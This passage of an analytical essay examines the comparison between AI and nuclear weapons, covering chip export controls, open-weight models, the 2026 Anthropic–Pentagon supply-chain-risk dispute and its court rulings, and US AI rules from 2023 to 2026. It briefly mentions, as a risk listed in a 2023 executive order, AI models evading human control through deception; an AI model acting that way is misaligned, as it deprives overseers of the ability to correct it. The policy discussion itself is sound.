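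Mazarr also thinks the plan reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on each side being able to hit back after an attack, so neither gained by striking first, whereas sabotage rewards the side that does. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that they are proposing pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

The comparison with Iran is more accurate than the one with mutual assured destruction, but less reassuring. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with after Stuxnet or the American bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025, whereas China and the United States could each respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack and to disperse and protect their data centres, but Hendrycks and Khoja worry that heavy protection would look like preparation for a bid to dominate.

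### Chips and uranium

The third premise requires something that governments can control, which for nuclear weapons is uranium and plutonium. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civil nuclear plants to check that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material to weapons. For AI, the nearest equivalent to these materials is the advanced chip.

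The comparison holds in some important ways. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that nobody can make a bomb or a large language model without scarce physical inputs, and that few countries have enough of them. The most advanced AI chips also depend on few companies. Nvidia dominates their design and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Officials who want to track the chips can therefore start with a handful of companies.

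Chips are much harder to track than uranium once they leave the factory. Nuclear material gives off radiation that instruments can detect. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. A chip in a crate of electronics gives off no such signal, and smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of chips into China. Inspectors also have no way to measure whether a data centre is training a model to translate text or to design weapons.

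Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability, whereas physics sets a lower limit on the nuclear material in a bomb. Chip controls also give China a reason to develop its own chip industry. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a cartel works only while outsiders can't get the goods elsewhere. They expect export controls to provide a useful delay, but to achieve much less than nuclear controls did.

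The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest once a model has been trained. Uranium stays inside the bomb, so controlling uranium also limits the number of bombs. Chips are used to produce a model's weights, which anyone can then copy onto other chips. Once a developer publishes the weights, hardware controls can't determine who has the model. They can still limit how much someone does with it, because running a million copies takes a great many chips. A government would need those chips to have AI do the work of a large research institute, though a terrorist could get advice from a single copy.

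This is a problem for *Superintelligence Strategy* because chip controls are meant to stop terrorists but do more to slow rival governments. Protecting model weights from theft would help against terrorists, but only until a developer publishes a model of similar ability. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would not stop their release. Keeping advanced AI from terrorists therefore requires agreement between rival governments, which under the paper's strategy would also be threatening each other's data centres.

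### Private companies and the missing Hiroshima

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but companies lead in AI. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies produced 51 notable AI models and governments produced two. They think this makes controls harder, because companies have the talent and a strong incentive to find loopholes.

Private development doesn't always make AI harder to contain, though. The US government can order an American company to keep its weights secret, an authority it doesn't have over a foreign government such as Russia's. Private contractors also did much of the work on the atomic bomb. DuPont, for example, built the reactors that made its plutonium. The commercial motive to reach as many customers as possible has no nuclear parallel, but it doesn't force a company to publish its weights. The company can sell answers to the whole world from its own servers,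 and keeping the weights secret may help it charge for them.

Another objection is that nuclear controls grew out of a shared horror that AI hasn't produced. Klyman and Piliero say nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that policymakers won't need a similar catastrophe before they act on AI. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* accepts that no comparable event has demonstrated AI's dangers, but calls it too simple to say that the shock of 1945 persuaded leaders to stop proliferation.

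The Baruch Plan failed within about a year of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, serious negotiations on a treaty began only in 1965, when the superpowers expected a wave of new nuclear states. The US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had expected that eight more countries might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did.

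Fear that more countries would get nuclear weapons therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the memory of Hiroshima, and governments could feel the same fear about AI without a disaster. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish research institute FIIA, adds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped create the stigma around nuclear weapons. So the moral consensus came partly after the agreement. Still, everyone at the 1965 negotiations knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, while AI experts disagree about whether the danger is real. That disagreement is probably a bigger obstacle to an AI agreement than the lack of a disaster.

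### What it would cost

Countries that gave up nuclear weapons didn't have to give up much else. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and a country can buy reactor fuel without learning to make bombs. Klyman and Piliero note that nearly 50 countries have arrangements with the United States under which they receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves.

AI is a general-purpose technology, so restrictions could affect hospitals, schools and most businesses. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to build on the agencies and standards that already govern areas such as medicine and aviation. Klyman and Piliero object that AI's peaceful uses can't be separated from its harmful ones, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

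An AI service, however, resembles a fuel agreement in that the customer gets the benefit while the provider keeps the dangerous part. Filters on such a service are a much less reliable safeguard than the difference between reactor fuel and bomb material, and a country that depends on a foreign provider has to worry that the provider will spy on it or cut off its access. But people would lose much less from a ban on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models than from a ban on using them.

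Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a few months' delay could help defenders prepare. They object to a permanent regime, which they think would have to become steadily stricter as models became cheaper to build. They set a higher standard for measures that act before harm happens, restrict people who didn't cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. Uranium controls do the first two, since they restrict power companies that have never built a bomb, and most people accept them because the danger is great and the controls work fairly well. The higher standard is reasonable, but whether AI controls can meet it depends on the first and third premises.

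The two critics prefer resilience, meaning defences that work wherever an attack comes from. Laboratories that make DNA to order could screen their customers better, and governments could pay experts to find flaws in the software that hospitals and power grids use. They admit that this requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly. Restrictions on AI companies are easier to impose and, they write, "morally satisfying", because they put the burden on the companies that create the risk. Moral satisfaction is a poor reason to choose a policy, but it is not evidence that the policy is wrong.

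Resilience and non-proliferation can support each other, because slowing the spread of AI gives defenders time. They conflict when defenders need the models that a government wants to restrict. *AI as Normal Technology* concedes that non-proliferation would be appealing, and perhaps necessary, if future AI were a superintelligence, but it considers superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. Much of the dispute with Hendrycks is therefore about what AI will be able to do, and only a little is about whether AI resembles uranium.

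### Khosla, Andreessen and the Manhattan Project

The nuclear comparison can also be an accusation. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) describes an argument that began in March 2024, when the investor Vinod Khosla defended OpenAI against a lawsuit from Elon Musk. Marc Andreessen, another investor, accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open-source AI. Khosla asked, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He said that AI was more serious for national security than the Manhattan Project, that America was in a "tech economic war" with China, and that winning it was "exactly what patriotism is about".

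Khosla's question about the Manhattan Project is hard to answer because few people want to say yes. It turns a disagreement about software licences into a test of loyalty, in which publishing a model looks like giving bomb designs to an enemy. But Khosla's stated reason for keeping AI closed was largely economic and political competition with China, whereas the Manhattan Project was secret because it was building a weapon that could destroy a city. If competition with China were enough to make publication unpatriotic, publishing research on batteries or cancer drugs would be unpatriotic too.

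Andreessen replied by taking the comparison literally. If AI were like nuclear weapons, he wrote, OpenAI should have armed guards, security vetting and constant surveillance of its staff. Instead, it had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and he assumed China was downloading its work every night. He then called the exercise absurd, because "AI isn't nukes, it's math".

Andreessen was in effect asking for consistency. People who invoke the Manhattan Project against publication, but not against poor security at a company they support, are using only the part of the comparison that suits them. Khosla partly met the challenge by agreeing that the government should protect leading AI companies and require better security. If Andreessen was right about the spying, secrecy was doing little to keep the models from China, although it might still have kept them from people without an intelligence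 service.

Both men had money at stake. Khosla's firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI kept the weights of its leading models private. Andreessen's firm had recently led an investment in Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models, and he sat on the board of Meta, which published them too. His firm had also reportedly bought OpenAI shares, so his interests were mixed. These investments are a reason to check both men's claims carefully, but they aren't evidence of which man was right.

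### Electricity and mathematics

People who reject the nuclear comparison should have to defend their own comparisons in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, mainly to forecast how quickly AI will change the economy. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before they gained much from it. The same cause applies to AI, since companies have to reorganise to benefit from it too, and this is a good reason to expect slow economic change.

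How quickly organisations adopt a technology has little bearing on misuse. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their later essay, an attacker does not need to wait for organisations to adopt a technology to cause harm with it. He can download a model and start the same day.

Electricity is even less helpful as a guide to who should have AI. Governments let almost anyone buy electricity and regulate wiring and appliances instead. That works because a careless customer may burn down a house but can't use electricity to start an epidemic. The same reasoning applies to translation, tutoring and nearly everything else people do with AI. It stops applying if a model can help one person kill thousands, which is the first premise. Anyone who cites electricity to prove that AI is safe enough to share, or nuclear weapons to prove that it isn't, has assumed the answer.

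Running a model is arithmetic on a huge list of numbers, as Andreessen says when he calls it "math", but this doesn't explain why people should be free to publish the model. The calculations for a hydrogen bomb are also mathematics, so a rule that exempts mathematics from control would exempt them too, unless Andreessen added a further distinction.

Governments leave mathematics alone mostly because people learn from it, and because officials who could license theorems could suppress ideas. Both reasons also apply to a paper that explains how to train a model, but they apply less strongly to the model's weights. Researchers study weights to learn how models work and where they fail, but most people download them to run the model, and nobody can read billions of numbers like a proof.

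Mathematics also can't be taken back once it is published. Any competent team can use a public method, so trying to suppress the well-known techniques behind today's models would be futile. But this irreversibility counts against Andreessen when a company has trained a model that nobody else can match, because the company can still withhold the model and couldn't take it back after publishing it.

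## If AI is a weapon, who may own it?

A company that withholds its model's weights keeps the model for itself, and anyone who thinks the model is like a weapon can ask whether a private company should have it at all. Americans argued over a version of this question in the 1990s, when officials justified requiring a licence for encryption by comparing it to a weapon. Some opponents of the rules replied that if encryption was a munition, citizens had a right to it under the Second Amendment, which protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms".

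The argument was partly a joke, and it was legally weak. Most federal courts then thought the Second Amendment protected only weapons connected with militia service. The Supreme Court rejected that view in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), holding that people may keep a handgun at home for self-defence. The opinion quoted an eighteenth-century dictionary that defined arms as "weapons of offence, or armour of defence", and encryption fits the second half of that definition fairly well. But the officials who wrote the Munitions List were deciding which exports to control, not interpreting the Constitution. A right to keep a rifle at home doesn't imply a right to ship rifles abroad without a licence, and Americans could already use any encryption they liked within the United States.

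The right to bear arms is only one of the rules that might apply to AI if it is compared to a weapon. American law has several rules about who may own dangerous things.

| Source case | Who may have it in the United States | The same rule for a powerful AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Handgun | Most adults | Anyone may run it |
| Working tank gun | Private owners who register it with the federal government, where state law allows | Each user needs approval |
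| Reactor fuel | Licensed companies, subject to inspection | Companies may own it on a regulator's conditions |
| Nerve gas | Nobody, apart from small amounts for research and protection | Nobody may build it |
| Nuclear bomb | The federal government | The government owns it, though contractors may help build it |

The rule on ownership can also change while the object stays the same. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US government owned all fissile material in the country. Congress let private companies run licensed reactors from 1954 and own the fuel from 1964. "Treat AI like nuclear technology" could therefore mean a state monopoly or a licensed private industry.

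### Two uses the Pentagon wanted

In January 2026, Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that it would be a big mistake to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, as the US government was preparing to do. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes him as saying, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." He was arguing for one rule, a ban on selling to a dangerous buyer.

By then Anthropic was in a dispute with the U.S. government, described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence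 and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets with no human involved.

That autumn, officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Amodei had different kinds of reasons for the two refusals. He considered mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values, even where it was legal. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he thought AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and objected only that current models weren't reliable enough to control them. Better models could in time remove that objection.

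On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that he had many other suppliers and none of them would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply.

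Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. A government could believe both about a bomb, which is a danger or an asset depending on who has it. But a saboteur would willingly sign a contract, so it is odd to offer to drop a charge of likely sabotage if the suspect signs one.

Amodei refused on February 26, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. Officials responded by describing the disagreement about contract terms as a question of patriotism. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. That night OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its models for classified work.

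The formal designation followed on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and told him, "I think we are very close here."

### The designation in court

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won the first round in California on March 26. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the military gets its AI (quoted in Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

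In her final ruling in the California case on August 27, Judge Rita Lin held that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the law. Michael's memo had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't change a model once the military had installed it, or see what the military asked it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Their remaining argument was that they couldn't trust the company. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

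The Pentagon's argument about reliability was stronger. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. No commander would want to wait on the phone for a supplier's permission. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to this sort of "operational uncertainty". That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to tell every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic.

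The D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the government on September 25. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim.

The two courts applied differently worded laws. The one before Lin covered the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. The other law ends a similar list with "otherwise manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean only skilfully operating or controlling something. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without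 having a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the department considered unreasonable.

Lin's ruling remained in force, so one designation was unlawful while the other stood. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Samuel Morse predicted on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the full court would agree to do so, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

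Both laws concern the security of government computer systems, so the judges could rule without deciding whether AI is like a weapon. Commentators had begun discussing that question within days of Hegseth's announcement.

### From what governments do to what Anthropic should do

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, turned Amodei's remark about North Korea against him. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

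1. AI is becoming as powerful as nuclear weapons, or more so.
2. A company that controls something so powerful, and sets terms for its use, is building a power base that could rival the US military.
3. No government will tolerate such a rival.
4. Anthropic must therefore leave decisions about how its models are used to Congress and the President, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

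Thompson takes the first premise from Amodei. He supports the third with a view of international relations in which law matters only when someone can enforce it. He observes that the United States could bomb Iran but can't do the same to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. He argues that if a private company had developed such weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would be "absolutely incentivized to destroy that company".

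Up to this point Thompson is making a conditional prediction, because he says that current models are "obviously not yet so powerful". He then concludes that Anthropic "needs to align itself with that reality". This could be advice about survival, which needs only the prediction and the assumption that Anthropic wants to survive. But he also writes that it "simply isn't tolerable" for the United States to allow an independent centre of power, which sounds like a judgement about who is in the right. A prediction can't support that judgement. If a mugger is likely to shoot anyone who resists, his victim has a good reason to hand over her wallet, but the threat doesn't give him a right to it.

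Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, had argued that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should regulate the military. He pointed out that even modest limits require someone to decide what counts as autonomous or defensive, and he thought voters should be able to remove whoever decides. Thompson agrees and says that Amodei is unelected and unaccountable, but he insists that his own argument is "more basic and brutal" and doesn't depend on Luckey's. Without a moral premise like Luckey's, Thompson has explained why a government might crush Anthropic but hasn't shown that Anthropic did anything wrong.

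### The monopoly on force

Noah Smith, an economist and a friend of Amodei's, gives the argument a firmer basis in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He holds that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force, because it can't make laws or keep the public safe if a private militia could defeat it. He says this is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. (Many states also allow people to own a registered tank with a working main gun, though Smith says Americans can't.) He argues that if AI will be as powerful as a nuclear weapon, a company that demands full control of it is asking to own one. Smith concludes that Anthropic must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

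Smith's version includes a reason to want the state to win. Anthropic relies on courts to enforce its contracts and protect it from Hegseth, and courts have no power over anyone who can defeat the army. So even people who dislike the current government have an interest in keeping private armies weaker than the public one.

But a state can keep its monopoly on force and still allow extensive private ownership. American companies design and build fighter jets, and the state keeps its monopoly by controlling who may buy and fly them. Refusing to sell something also isn't a use of force. Anthropic had told the Pentagon it wouldn't supply Claude for two purposes, and had offered to help replace Claude if the Pentagon preferred another supplier. Smith's argument would apply to a company whose AI could defeat the army, but no company had such an AI in February 2026.

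In the second half of the essay, Smith uses the same comparison to support a different rule. He imagines an angry teenager who uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to obtain a deadly virus. Smith worries that the public has such tools with no licensing, monitoring or central control. He admits that governments let the public own cars, which can also kill, because the economy depends on them, and that AI agents may be similarly valuable. He suspects the main reason governments haven't regulated agents as weapons is that nobody has yet used one for a terrible attack.

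A rule designed for Eric would do little to limit Anthropic's power and might increase it, because a licensing system for users would require AI companies to check their customers and turn some away. The monopoly on force, as Smith applies it, would limit a company's freedom to turn away the government. The two rules could coexist, as they do for explosives, but each needs its own justification.

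### A factory, or a whole industrial revolution

In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, why the United States should let private companies build AI for profit when it doesn't let them build nuclear weapons. People in the industry had used the nuclear comparison to argue for export controls and international cooperation, and Thompson asked why they applied it almost everywhere except to their own ownership of AI.

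Clark answered that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to decide which products may leave it. Anthropic had worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, to test its models' knowledge of nuclear technology and keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. Clark thought companies should find dangerous abilities in their models and work with the government to remove them.

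Clark's reply narrows the first premise by claiming that only a minority of AI's capabilities resemble a nuclear weapon. But the factory comparison is awkward for a company that wants to stay private, because no government would leave a factory that made nuclear weapons in private hands just because it also made scooters. It would take over at least the weapons line, and perhaps the whole factory. Clark's answer works only if the company can reliably remove the weapon-like capabilities. It also doesn't address the dispute with the Pentagon, which he said he couldn't discuss. Officials there wanted to use Claude for more purposes, while Anthropic was trying to restrict some uses.

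In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialisation, which changed every part of the economy. He argues that Ben Thompson's logic would have let governments seize any factory and destroy any manufacturer that refused their terms. Industrialisation also produced chemical weapons, bombers and eventually nuclear bombs, but free societies restricted those weapons and left most of industry alone. Patel wants governments to do the same with AI by banning destructive uses such as cyberattacks. He also wants them to pass laws against their own misuse of AI for surveillance.

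The comparison makes clear how much a state would control if it took over AI. But free societies have also commandeered industry in emergencies. In 1942 the US government stopped manufacturers from making civilian cars so that their factories could produce tanks and aircraft. Ten years later President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. Under the industrial precedent, then, a government can have great power over private companies, as long as the legislature grants it. That is more power than Patel suggests, though much less than Ben Thompson's third premise implies.

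### Other suppliers

In his second reply, Patel disputes the premise that Anthropic could become a rival to the state. He agrees that if a single company could build nuclear weapons, no government would accept its veto over their use. But the Pentagon could buy from about half a dozen other AI companies. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI's agreement confirmed this within days. Because the Pentagon could replace Anthropic within a week, Anthropic had very little power over it.

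This is the most damaging reply to Thompson's argument as he applied it in 2026. It is less effective against Smith, who predicted that if several companies had superhuman AI, the world would have several warlords instead of one emperor. To answer Smith, Patel needs to show that the companies would stay roughly level with one another and with the government. Patel expects this, and thinks that within about a year anybody will be able to train a model as good as today's best. But he says that if one company gained an overwhelming lead and could build robot armies that nobody else could match, he would no longer want it in private hands. He and Thompson therefore disagree mainly about how concentrated AI will be.

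Competition also makes Anthropic's refusal harder to rely on. As Patel admits, if many companies can supply an AI that watches camera feeds, at least one of them will sell it to the government. He admires the refusal for helping to establish a norm, but thinks only laws can prevent mass surveillance.

Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI risk and other global problems, argued that if government officials had concluded that AI companies were building private nuclear weapons, they would have worried about the whole industry. They would have tried to stop designs from leaking to China, proposed laws to Congress, and kept AI researchers on their side. Instead they punished one company over the terms of a contract. OpenAI's more accommodating terms wouldn't make it any less able to build a rival to the military.

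Thompson could answer that a government confronts only the companies that defy it. That would explain why Anthropic was the target, but it would also mean that officials were reacting to the refusal and not to the power of the technology, and they could react the same way to a company that made boots. Five months later, Judge Lin reached a similar view of the motive. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and noted that they were still discussing how to use Claude Mythos Preview. The D.C. Circuit majority saw a genuine concern about reliability. Neither the judge nor the majority described officials as trying to stop a private company from acquiring something like a nuclear arsenal. Thompson's forecast may still come true, but the designation is poor evidence for it.

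### What the government may do to a company that refuses

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, accepts more of the government's case than the other critics do. In passages that Smith quotes, he writes that it doesn't sound right for companies to impose limits on the military's use of technology, and that the military probably shouldn't agree to such limits. But two administrations had agreed to them. He thinks the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain why. By threatening the rest of Anthropic's business, officials told every company in America, "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". Ball considers the threat an attack on private property. He and Patel joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

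He disputes the conclusion, not the three premises. Even if AI is like a nuclear weapon and no state will tolerate a private rival, it matters how the state imposes its will. Property rights have limits, since nobody may own a nuclear bomb. But the United States took control of fissile material in 1946 through an act of Congress that applied to everyone and provided for compensation. Hegseth used social media to announce his ban, and Lin found that he had no legal authority for much of it.

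Patel similarly distinguishes between declining a deal and trying to ruin the other party. He says that as defence secretary he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms himself. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's access to his Starlink satellites if Musk decided that a war lacked authorisation from Congress. No army could depend on a supplier like that.

Wiblin thinks that Thompson slides from describing how powerful people behave to telling everyone else to accept it. This is a fair criticism of the argument, but a little hard on Thompson, who called the designation an extreme measure and said he didn't want Anthropic destroyed. In reply to Luckey, Wiblin says that the state in a democracy can't force people to work on projects they oppose under threat of ruin. He also cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to favour letting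 AI companies restrict military use as to oppose it. The poll is weak support, because voters don't usually settle military contracts and might change their minds in a crisis. The point about compulsion is stronger, because Luckey's argument shows that elected leaders should decide how the military fights, and they can do that while a company declines to help.

Marc Andreessen accused Anthropic's defenders of hypocrisy, because the people who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin replied that someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when he closes them to collect bribes. Likewise, wanting the government to set safety rules for AI companies doesn't commit anyone to approving everything it might do to them.

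### What Amodei's comparison cost him

Amodei's comparison depended on the buyer. Selling nuclear weapons to North Korea would be wrong because its government is hostile and might use them, and he thought China would be dangerous with advanced chips for a similar reason. His reasoning wasn't about who should own such things in the United States. But he had chosen a weapon that only governments may own, and Thompson could draw a conclusion about Anthropic from the weapon's power alone. Amodei couldn't easily reply that AI is much less powerful than a nuclear bomb, because he had spent years warning that it might become more powerful than one.

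Anthropic has suggested a different analogy for its own regulation. Its safety roadmap, which Patel quotes, suggests that the right regulatory model for the most advanced systems may be "closer to nuclear energy or financial regulation" than to current rules for software. Patel fears that this kind of regulation could be used against the company too, because an official with power over "threats to national security" or "autonomy risk" could apply either label to a model that refuses to help with surveillance.

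Nuclear energy would also have been a better comparison for Amodei to use in January. A private company can own a uranium enrichment plant in the United States if it has a licence, but selling one to North Korea would be an outrage. Chips are more like an enrichment plant than a bomb, because chips and enrichment plants are both equipment for making the dangerous thing. The comparison supports a ban on the sale without implying that the state should own the seller, although it would have conveyed much less of the danger he had in mind.

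## What AI rules took from the weapons comparison, 2023–2026

Governments can ignore a comparison with weapons, as the US did when it allowed the chip sales to China that Amodei had compared to arming North Korea. They can also repeat such a comparison while making a rule they wanted for other reasons, so its use in the debate over a rule doesn't show that it shaped the rule.

1. Does the legal text use categories from weapons law?
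2. Did officials argue from the comparison, preferably before they made the decision?
3. Would commercial or strategic interests, or the legal powers officials happened to have, explain the result without it?

If the rule would probably have been much the same without the comparison, the comparison only decorated it.

A rule can also mention weapons without comparing anything to them. Many governments restrict sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, because people have made bombs from it. Supporters of that restriction are making a claim about cause and effect, not saying that fertiliser is like a bomb. Several of the AI rules rest on the same kind of claim.

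### "Dual-use" in the 2023 order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that defined a "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. It counted as dual-use if it was large and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

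The first example is the fertiliser argument, and the third has no counterpart in weapons law. "Dual-use" was used here in its wider sense of having both good and bad uses, since a model could meet the definition without any military use.

Biden's order required companies to tell the government when they were training a covered model, who held its weights, how they protected them, and what their safety tests had found. It didn't require anyone to get permission. Until the Commerce Department wrote detailed criteria, the reporting duty depended on training computation rather than the order's definition, and applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry without asking Congress again.

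The fear that AI would help people make weapons shaped President Biden's executive order on AI, but comparing AI to a weapon had very little effect on it. Companies would have had to file the same reports if the order had called their models "high-risk" instead of "dual-use". President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent reporting rule.

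### Asking for evidence first

Biden had also told Commerce to study open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024. The agency kept the phrase "dual-use foundation models" in the title but advised against restricting the models' publication for now. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be.

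NTIA looked at marginal risk, the risk that publishing a model's weights adds beyond the risk from closed models and older technology. If an open-weight model can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, but a library book explains it just as well, publishing the weights adds little risk. NTIA recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and restrict publication only if the added risk justified it.

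The arms officials who blocked the export of Karn's disk didn't have to ask whether foreigners could already get the same code. NTIA made that question central to its report, so the report is good evidence that an agency can use a label with a military history without adopting a military rule.

One objection to NTIA's approach is that nobody can withdraw a model after publication, so officials who wait for proof of harm may get it too late. Part of the answer is that closed models usually reach a given ability first, so the government can measure the danger in those models before an open-weight model catches up. But if the gap is only a few months, officials have to work quickly.

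### Four months on the control list

In the last days of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly to limit how many advanced chips each country could buy. The rule gave close allies almost unrestricted access, gave China and other countries under US arms embargoes almost none, and set quotas for most of the rest. Buyers could exceed these quotas by meeting security standards.

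The rule also put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and allied countries. Officials exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best published one, effectively accepting NTIA's point that there is little use in restricting weights anyone can download.

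The AI Diffusion Rule resembled nuclear non-proliferation more than any other American measure on AI. Officials restricted a scarce input, grouped countries by how much they trusted them, and offered access in return for security, much as in the American agreements on reactor fuel. They justified the rule partly by the danger that AI would help people build weapons of mass destruction, but they also wanted the leading data centres to stay in the United States and allied countries. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* mentions both weapons development and the location of data centres as issues for any replacement rule. The chip controls against China, in place since 2022, were a closer precedent than anything from nuclear history. The nuclear comparison may have influenced the rule's structure, but rivalry with China could explain most of it.

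The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Officials said the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and complained that it treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. These objections were about trade and diplomacy, and officials could make them without showing that the weights were harmless. A year later, some of the same officials wanted a way to control a model.

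### A commission on chips

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, and that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia's newer chips stayed off limits. In January, the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with a case-by-case review. Exporters had to show, among other things, that the sales wouldn't cause shortages for American customers and that the buyer had adequate security procedures.

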